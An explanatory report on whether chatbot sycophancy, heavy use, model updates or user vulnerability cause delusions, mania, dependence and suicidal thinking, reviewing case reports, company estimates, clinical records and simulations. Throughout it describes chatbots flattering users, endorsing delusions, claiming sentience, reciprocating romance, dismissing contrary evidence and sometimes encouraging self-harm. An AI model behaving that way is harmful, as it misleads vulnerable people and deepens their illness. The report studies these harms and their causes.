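# What causes mental health harms linked to chatbot use: sycophancy, heavy use or model updates?

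## What harms are reported, and what would it mean for a chatbot to cause them?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. People use them for work, study and comfort. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had turned to a chatbot for their mental health. Since 2025, patients, families, clinicians and plaintiffs have linked chatbots to delusions, mania, dependence and suicide, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame the software's tendency to agree with its users, while others blame long hours of use, changes to particular models, or the vulnerability of the people affected.

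The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, is among the best documented. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells it from reporting in The New York Times. Torres had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and had to detach his mind from it to escape. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut off his family. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) adds that Torres had asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation, and that he came to spend up to 16 hours a day talking to it. His chat transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him but kept talking to it. He survived the episode. Possible causes include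 the replies that confirmed his ideas, the hours he spent chatting, and the ketamine, which can itself distort perception.

### The kinds of harm

A delusion is a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a wider state of impaired contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought. The chatbot cases mostly involve delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes three recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or the discovery of hidden truths, contact with a conscious or god-like AI, and a romance that the user believes the AI returns. Hallucinations are rare in these reports, and the few clear accounts come from people who were also losing sleep. Most cases start with ordinary use and gradually drift into delusion. When user and chatbot build on each other's false claims over a long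 exchange, this is called a delusional spiral.

Mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy with racing thoughts and rash decisions, may come about differently. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that a chatbot could contribute in four ways, by reinforcing elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging hypersexuality, and keeping the person awake. He tried this out by posing as a man in a hypomanic state on a new ChatGPT account. ChatGPT praised his energy, followed his jumps from topic to topic, helped him draft a flirtatious message to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and elaborated his plan for an astrological cryptocurrency. This was one conversation, and Østergaard acknowledged that he may have led the chatbot toward these replies. If he is right about the four ways, a chatbot could worsen mania without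 confirming any false belief, for example by responding enthusiastically to a real success.

Suicidal thinking can also arise in different ways. In some reports, a person already in despair received replies that seemed to encourage it. Diel and colleagues caution that these accounts come from the press and from lawsuits whose allegations the courts had not yet decided. In other cases, the suicidal thoughts followed a delusion. *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (KIOS, 2026) describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. He took the claims to Google's chatbot Gemini, which eventually told him this was impossible. When ChatGPT conceded the point, he felt overwhelming shame and began to have suicidal thoughts. By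 his own account, he had no earlier mental health problems. Because his suicidal thoughts began after he stopped believing in the discovery, a study that stopped following people once their delusions ended would miss them.

Dependence means use that a person struggles to cut back, with signs such as craving, withdrawal and neglect of other interests. Researchers have studied it far more than delusions. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 36 concern dependence and seven concern "AI psychosis". However, the measures of dependence vary in quality. Some researchers adapted questionnaires about smartphone or social media addiction, and some of the newer scales may mix emotional reliance with practical reliance. A programmer who needs a chatbot for work could then get a similar score to someone who cannot bear a day without talking to one.

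Isolation and low mood are the least specific of the harms, and they occur both before and after the others. In the same review, Danish high school students who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than the rest, and they named loneliness and bad mood as triggers for using them. Isolation came later for Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Canada whose story appears in The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026). He thought he had solved the great problems of physics with ChatGPT's help, and grew isolated when nobody wanted to hear about it. He was admitted to hospital involuntarily twice, his marriage ended, and he now suffers from depression.

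### The term "AI psychosis"

Press reports group much of this under the name "AI psychosis". The idea goes back to an editorial that Østergaard published in Schizophrenia Bulletin in August 2023. As Dolan summarises it, Østergaard argued that when a conversation feels alive but the user knows the other party is a machine, the dissonance could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirmed their far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases and illustrated the risk with invented ones. Lehrer notes in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* that the phrase itself took hold later, and news outlets spread it in mid-2025. In an interview for Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard has since said that he is personally quite certain of a causal link, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests the hypothesis.

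Many researchers now avoid the phrase "AI psychosis", partly because it is inaccurate. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, called "psychosis" a misnomer in an interview with Wired and preferred "AI delusional disorder" (quoted in O'Toole, 2025, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*). Au Yeung and colleagues add that people already apply the label to mania without psychosis and to intense emotional dependence, and that it can stigmatise patients. They also note that existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may cover some of the cases. Their most relevant objection here is that the phrase implies that chatbots cause the illness, when a chatbot may only supply the subject of a delusion that the person would have developed anyway. The term "AI-associated delusions", meaning delusions that arise or worsen alongside chatbot use,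 does not assume a cause.

Some people still defend or use the popular label "AI psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that having a name prompts clinicians to ask about chatbot use, much as the recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. Millar says the label describes what he went through. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) keeps a version of it, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it as a description without making a causal claim.

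Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes how the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors sort cases of "AI psychosis" by whether the AI was the catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of the delusion. A catalyst sets off the delusion, an amplifier strengthens an existing one, and a co-author contributes to its content. If the AI is only the object, meaning that the delusion is about it, it may have caused nothing, because people had delusions about technology long before chatbots.

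### Four candidate explanations

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It comes largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use after the model has learned to predict text. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Au Yeung and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not those answers were accurate. The training therefore rewards agreement even when it is false, and produces sycophancy without anyone intending it. Ordinary users also encourage sycophancy, since according to Chandra and colleagues they often give agreeable answers good feedback and spend more time with agreeable chatbots.

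Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on how it is defined. Au Yeung and colleagues cite SycEval, a test that uses mathematics and medical questions, for a rate of 14.66%, which counts models dropping a correct answer to agree with a mistaken user. Chandra and colleagues cite the same test for a rate of 50% to 70%, which is based on a broader definition. The lower figure measures something closer to what would worry a psychiatrist, but neither figure comes from conversations with people who are ill.

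**Usage intensity** is how much a person uses a chatbot, measured in minutes, messages, session length or months. Long use changes what the software does as well as what the person does. A model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so each time the user writes, the product sends it the earlier conversation again, and the model bases its reply on that text. The amount of earlier conversation it reads is the context length. If the user and the chatbot agreed at the tenth message that the user had made a historic discovery, that claim can still be part of the input at the two-hundredth. Cross-chat memory carries information about the user into later conversations, so opening a new chat may not give a clean start. Kumari and Otermans suggest that when a chatbot brings up personal details and earlier talks, users can wrongly conclude that it understands them and shares their beliefs.

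**Model updates** are changes to a chatbot's underlying model or instructions, sometimes made without telling users. In the best-known example, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because the update was too sycophantic.

**User vulnerability** is anything that makes a person more likely to fall ill, such as an earlier psychosis, a family history, drug use or loss of sleep. Kumari and Otermans add loneliness, low self-esteem and stress, and suspect that these lead people both to use chatbots more and to develop delusions.

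These explanations often appear as rivals, but they can all be true of one case, because they describe different points along one chain:

*model update → more sycophantic replies → longer and more frequent use → less sleep and less contact with other people → a firmer false belief or a worse mood → harm*

Harm can occur without every step in the chain. Sycophantic replies can strengthen a belief in a short conversation, without heavy use, and a model can be sycophantic without a recent update. Vulnerability acts at several points, since a lonely person may respond more strongly to praise and have fewer friends to contradict it. The chain can also become a cycle when a person who feels worse returns to the chatbot for relief. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose such a cycle in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, with vulnerability, heavy engagement and sycophancy reinforcing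 one another. They leave out model updates, which belong at the start of the chain because an update changes the product for everyone at once.

So nobody can divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose a man became deluded only because a model was sycophantic and he used it every night for six weeks. Either a less sycophantic model or less use would have prevented the harm, so each factor accounts for all of it.

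### What "cause" means here

A chatbot harmed someone if that person would have fared better without it. The chatbot's effect is the difference between how a person fares with it, Y(1), and how the same person would have fared over the same months without it, Y(0). Only one of these outcomes happens, so researchers have to estimate the other from different people, the same person at another time, or a model.

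The answer also depends on the alternative being considered. We could compare what happened to Torres with what would have happened if he had used no chatbot, one that disputed his claims, or the same one for half an hour a day, and the results could differ. We need to compare two kinds of reply to judge the effect of sycophancy, and two amounts of use to judge the effect of usage intensity. Chandra and colleagues simulate the user, so they can change how often the chatbot responds sycophantically and hold everything else fixed. They show that sycophancy can produce a delusional spiral in a simplified reasoner, but they don't estimate how many real people it has harmed.

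Three questions are easy to run together here:

- Can chatbots cause this kind of harm?
- How much of it have they caused in a population?
- Did a chatbot cause this person's harm?

An example with invented numbers shows how different the answers can be. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot for a year and 30 of them have a first psychotic episode, but only 20 would have had one if the chatbot had not existed. Then chatbots can cause psychosis, and this one added ten episodes, but we can't tell from the totals which ten. Based on these figures alone, the chance that the chatbot made the difference for any one of the 30 patients is one in three, or higher if it also prevented episodes in other people. A court deciding about one patient needs evidence about that patient, such as the timing of symptoms and the text of the chats. A single thoroughly convincing case would show that harm is possible,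 but not how common it is.

### Why an association is not yet an effect

In real data, nobody observes the 20 episodes that would have happened anyway. Researchers instead compare heavy chatbot users with light users, and the two groups differ in other ways. **Confounding** is the distortion that arises when a third factor affects both chatbot use and mental health. For example, a man who has just moved to a city where he knows nobody may talk to a chatbot every evening and also become depressed, both because he is alone. Comparing him with a sociable light user would make the chatbot look harmful even if it did nothing. The effects of product changes can be confounded too. One user in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* dates her spiral to an expansion of ChatGPT's memory in April 2025. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in the same month, so the date alone is not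 enough to separate the effect of memory from the effect of flattery.

**Reverse causation** here means that worsening mental health leads to heavier chatbot use. Diel and colleagues describe a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first assessment predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape mediated the link, which suggests that the teenagers were using chatbots to cope. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows which came first. However, the study was observational and concerned anxiety and depression in adolescents, so it cannot rule out that heavy use contributes to delusions in adults.

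A **mediator** is a step on the path from cause to effect. If sycophancy leads to longer use and longer use leads to harm, then usage intensity is a mediator. The common statistical precaution of comparing only users with equal hours would then remove the part of sycophancy's effect that comes from longer use, and a researcher might conclude that sycophancy is harmless. Sleep is harder to classify because losing it can be a cause or a result of chatbot use. Torous counts lost sleep among the other possible explanations for these cases, while Østergaard lists it among the ways a chatbot might bring on mania. Both can be right, since someone who already lies awake may open a chatbot at three in the morning, and someone absorbed in a chatbot may stay up until three. Researchers need to adjust for sleep in the first case but not the second, and they need records of which came first to tell the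 two apart.

**Effect modification** is a difference in the size of an effect between groups. For example, chatbots might sharply raise the risk of delusions in people with a history of psychosis but barely raise it in others. Case counts alone cannot show this. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in which AI-related cases were rare overall and most common among patients in a first episode of psychosis. Those patients have delusions more often than other psychiatric patients whether or not they use a chatbot, so some of their delusions will involve AI simply because they use it. To show that chatbots affect them more strongly, researchers would need to compare similar users and non-users within each group and find a larger difference in delusions among patients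 prone to psychosis.

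## How many people are affected, and where do the numbers come from?

Nobody keeps a systematic count of mental health harms linked to chatbots. The numbers come from companies that analyse their own chat logs, from clinicians, and from people who volunteer their stories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the broadest figures. It estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about the same share show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the shares can't be added together. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800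 million. At that size, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

OpenAI produced these shares by writing detailed definitions of worrying conversations, reviewing the definitions with clinicians, and running a detection system over real traffic. The signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the result a lot. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so most of what the flagged users wrote that week probably looked ordinary.

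The estimate describes the users' condition but not the replies they got. It counts a woman who has lived with schizophrenia for twenty years and gets sensible advice from ChatGPT about her voices the same as a man whom ChatGPT has encouraged to think he is a prophet. It also covers only one period, after OpenAI had updated the default model and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. Without a matching figure from before those changes, we can't tell whether such signs were becoming more or less common.

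OpenAI's later publications do not fill that gap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a larger user count, more than 900 million a week, but no new share of users in distress. The company has since released MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations for testing chatbots. Emergencies make up 28.3% of them, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Those results measure the models' behaviour in a test, so they can't update the estimate of how many users are unwell.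 Applying the old 0.07% to 900 million users gives 630,000, but this assumes the share stayed the same while the product and its users changed.

ChatGPT is also only one product. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that Google claims more than 750 million active users for Gemini. Mills Rodrigo blames the companies' deliberate opacity for much of what the public does not know.

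### How many users would fall ill anyway?

More than half a million people a week sounds like an epidemic. To judge the figure, we need to know how many of ChatGPT's users would develop psychosis if chatbots had no effect on it. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies from before ChatGPT existed and found about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year. If ChatGPT's users fell ill at that rate, the calculation would be:

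*800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 first episodes a year, or about 4,100 a week*

The true number could be well above or below this, because rates vary widely between places and age groups, and ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of the populations in those studies.

The 4,100 are people who fall ill for the first time in a given week, while OpenAI's 560,000 can include people who have been ill for years, people with mania, and false alarms. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT multiplies psychosis more than a hundredfold. Someone whose symptoms last six months could appear in OpenAI's weekly figure 26 times but have only one first episode. Because people can be counted repeatedly, we also can't turn the weekly figure into a yearly one. The total for the year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million,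 if different people did each week.

The estimate of 213,000 does not measure harm either, because those people would fall ill anyway. Nobody has counted the first episodes that users actually have. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would cause more than 10,000 extra first episodes a year, but a rise from 213,000 to about 224,000 would be too small to detect because the starting figure is so uncertain.

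The calculation also shows that a growing number of cases is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. If thousands of users fall ill every week for unrelated reasons, reporters could find real, well-documented cases of people who became psychotic while using ChatGPT even if it were harmless. Press tallies of deaths have the same weakness. Digital Trends relays a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but the count can't show that deaths were more common than they would otherwise have been.

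### What Claude's replies looked like

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It examined the chatbot's replies as well as the users, looking for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs or with value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. One model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two are affiliated with the University of Toronto.

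The category closest to delusion is "reality distortion potential". About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) counted as severe, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In its summary, Anthropic reports severe distortion potential in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Some of the severe conversations resemble the published cases of delusional spirals. Over dozens of exchanges, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or were prophets, with words such as "CONFIRMED". The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Sycophancy therefore probably contributes, although Anthropic argues that reducing it would not be enough, because users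 also hand over their judgement.

"Potential" means only that a conversation could have misled someone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had, such as a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes or ending a relationship over a false belief. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because people who are misled may never show it in the chat. But the figure could also be too high, because one conversation can't show whether the user already held the belief before it began, and an AI rater may mistake a strange but true story for a delusion.

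The 0.076% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% because it is a share of conversations, not people. One person in a delusional spiral might account for dozens of conversations. The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used less for programming and more for personal conversation would have a higher overall rate even if it answered every question exactly as Claude does.

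Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal topics also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was spread over several months. The people giving feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users click thumbs down over a wrong answer, so troubling personal conversations make up more of the sample. The rise is therefore weak evidence that more users were coming to harm.

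Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways they tended to regret, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. A company that relied on complaints would hear about the regretted messages but miss many of the delusions, because a person who believes a false idea has no reason to complain about it.

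### Patients and their clinicians

Clinicians may notice harms that users miss. In Denmark, Olsen, Østergaard and colleagues searched the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and for misspellings such as "ChatJPT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and possible worsening of mania among the other consequences.

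By coincidence, 38 out of 54,000 is also 0.07%, but this figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinical notes described chatbot use that the researchers judged potentially harmful. The count misses cases where clinicians never asked about chatbots, and Østergaard calls the 38 the tip of the iceberg. He also thinks part of the increase in such notes over time reflects greater awareness among staff.

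A clinical note can show that a patient used a chatbot and got worse, but people in psychiatric care often get worse for other reasons. The true number of patients harmed could be higher than 38, because much goes unrecorded, or lower, if some of the 38 would have got worse anyway. Aarhus University acknowledges that the study does not show that chatbot use directly caused the harm, although Østergaard considers the evidence strong enough to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

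Outside hospitals, the best source is an April 2026 survey of 1,242 American psychologists, reported in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions.

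These are percentages of psychologists, and the percentages of patients could be far smaller. If 100 psychologists each see 30 patients who use chatbots, and 15 of the psychologists have one patient with delusions, then 15% of the psychologists report delusions but only 0.5% of the patients (15 of 3,000) have them. Figures for dependence also vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In the survey, 36% of psychologists reported dependence, while OpenAI reports heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users and Anthropic reports severe reliance in 1 in 2,500 conversations.

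The survey drew on a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists, but the completion rate was 6.3%, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. It also covers only people in therapy, as Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* points out. Nearly all respondents (97%) said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs. The 97% reflects professional opinion about a risk, whereas the 15% is closer to an observation, though it doesn't show whether the delusions began before the chatbot use. The psychologists also reported benefits, with 41% saying that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

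### Reports from users and relatives

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The support group's chief executive is a co-author, and two other authors receive OpenAI funding for separate research. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 185 reports, 95 from the affected people themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The median age of the people affected was 35.

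Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%), 47 of which included a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% mentioned social isolation, 33.0% a relationship breakdown and 16.8% job loss. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Eight reports mentioned recovery, while 30 described ongoing symptoms.

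Short accounts written after the event are hard to code. In 70.8% of reports, the two raters agreed on whether delusions were present. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A third rater settled the disagreements. Because the form invited reports of harm, the study can't show how common harm is among chatbot users. Morrin and colleagues present it as an early search for warning signs.

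The first-hand and second-hand accounts differ sharply:

| Feature of the account | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Affected person under 18 | 13% | 1% |

Part of the difference arises because people believe their own delusions. If a man is certain that he has awakened a conscious machine, his sister may describe this as a false belief, but he will not. Morrin and colleagues add that second-hand reports may describe more severe or more conspicuous cases. For example, a wife is more likely to fill in a form about her husband after he has lost his job than after he has made a few odd remarks.

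The version of the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about isolation, which probably raised that figure. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% covers only cases where the relative or friend mentioned one unprompted. The other 91% had not necessarily been well before they used a chatbot. The raters also agreed poorly on whether a report described a first mental illness (kappa 0.35).

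The same problem affects the figures most relevant to the cause. The raters recorded intensive use in 42 of the 185 reports (22.7%), but the form for relatives and friends had no question about hours of use. The other 143 reports may include many heavy users whose hours nobody mentioned, so the figure is not evidence against heavy use as a cause. Likewise, the chatbot did not necessarily disagree with the user in the 52 reports of delusions without clear validation, since those accounts may have left out what it wrote.

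ChatGPT appears in 126 reports (68.1%), which Morrin and colleagues suggest may reflect its market share. Gemini appears in only eight, although Google claims a comparable number of users. This could mean ChatGPT is riskier, or people use the two products differently. The gap could also come from the form, since the version for relatives and friends had a tick box for ChatGPT, but Gemini had to be typed in under "other". To compare the two products, researchers would need to know how many people used each one for long personal conversations.

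Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have influenced the content of the delusions. Of the 102 reports of delusions, 58 included grandiose beliefs and 35 included persecutory ones, as we might expect if flattery encourages people to feel great more than it makes them feel threatened. But people can have grandiose delusions without using a chatbot, so to test the idea, researchers would have to compare these proportions with those among similar patients who had not used one.

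## How could an agreeable chatbot strengthen a false belief?

One user who had come to believe that a chatbot was sentient gave it contrary evidence from articles and people the user knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had uncovered something that others had worked hard to suppress. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe this case and 18 others in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Through an online survey and the Human Line Project, they collected the logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from those people's relatives.

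The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a declaration of romantic interest or a claim that the user's ideas have historic importance. They then used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To check the scoring, human raters judged 20 messages for each code without seeing the model's results.

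| Content of the message | Average share of messages per participant | Sampled AI labels that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
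| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are probably too high for some codes. In a random sample of 280 messages, each checked for one code, the AI model applied the code to 49 and a majority of human raters applied it to only 25. The figure for grand significance is especially unreliable, because the human raters barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.17). Fiction can also be hard to distinguish from belief. One participant began by writing stories with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character, and it is hard to say which message first expressed a real belief.

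Moore and colleagues count the first three rows of the table as sycophancy, but these rows cover more than unwarranted agreement. A good therapist also restates what a patient has said, and some encouragement is deserved. The row about endorsing delusions is more relevant to whether chatbots strengthen false beliefs. In these logs, the chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did, but we can't tell from this who endorsed them first.

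The study's most serious limitation is that it has no comparison group of unharmed users. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so delusions were bound to be common in the rest. If 65% of chatbot messages to people who stay well are also affirming, affirmation can't by itself explain why these 19 were harmed. It might still be harmful when combined with something else, such as a belief that was already forming. To find out, researchers would need logs from unharmed users who talked to chatbots about similar subjects for just as long.

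### Romance and long conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in the chatbot. After such a message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual. Differences between users may explain part of these increases, since the usual level is an average that includes people who hardly discussed romance.

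Moore and colleagues also compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through. When a message from the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as when it didn't. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

The comparison shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations, but it can't show that they keep people talking. At a given relative position in a conversation, the number of messages left depends only on the conversation's total length. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, for example, there are 500 left, and halfway through one of 20 there are ten. Romance and claims of sentience may make conversations longer, or people who talk for hours may eventually get round to them. Moore and colleagues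 acknowledge both possibilities.

The researchers checked every message that the AI model had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbot soon discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is uncertain because human raters confirmed only three of the ten sampled replies that the AI model had labelled as encouraging or facilitating self-harm. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

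### How agreement alone can produce false certainty

Real chat logs can't separate a chatbot's agreement from everything else in a person's life. Chandra and colleagues removed everything else by simulating a user who reasons perfectly, has no mental illness and never gets tired. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe, which is true, or dangerous, which is false. She starts out undecided, giving each view a 50% chance. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

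1. The user states an opinion that reflects her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Because vaccines are safe, each report has a 60% chance of suggesting safety and a 40% chance of suggesting danger.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply passes on one of the two reports at random. A sycophantic reply gives whichever claim best supports what she has just said, even if it has to invent one.
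4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The chatbot doesn't know whether vaccines are safe and isn't trying to convince her of anything. It only supports whatever she said last.

We can follow her belief by using odds, which are the probability that vaccines are dangerous divided by the probability that they are safe. She knows that a report suggesting danger would turn up 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe. Each such report therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each report suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, her belief grows like this:

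| Reports of danger, minus reports of safety | Odds of danger | Belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 | 99.2% |

No single report is persuasive, but a surplus of 12 takes her past 99%, the point at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic. With an impartial chatbot she would very rarely get there, because most reports suggest safety. With a sycophantic one, what she says influences what she hears next. If she happens to voice the fear first, the chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again and get more support.

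Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic than when none were. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain of the falsehood, and the other half became certain of the truth only because they had happened to voice it early on.

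The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made claims at random, whatever the user had said. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. So in this simulation, false information was harmful by itself, and fitting it to the user's opinion made it more harmful.

#### A chatbot that only tells the truth

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues tried this and found fewer spirals, but sycophancy still increased them, because the chatbot could choose which of its two true reports to mention. Suppose it always picks the one that suits the user. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both reports suggest safety:

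*1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64*

She therefore hears a true report of danger 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears a report of danger only if both reports suggest it, which happens 16% of the time.

While she is undecided, these two figures average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if her belief in danger rises by chance above about 71%, she voices the fear so often that more than half of the reports she hears support it, and her belief tends to keep rising. Hearing three more reports that support the fear than oppose it is enough to push her belief past that level. Although every report is true, she is misled because she takes them for a fair sample.

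*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses different mathematics and finds a similar tipping point. Past that point, sycophantic feedback strengthens whatever view the user started with, and the user's opinion can settle on either of two interpretations, one of which is delusional.

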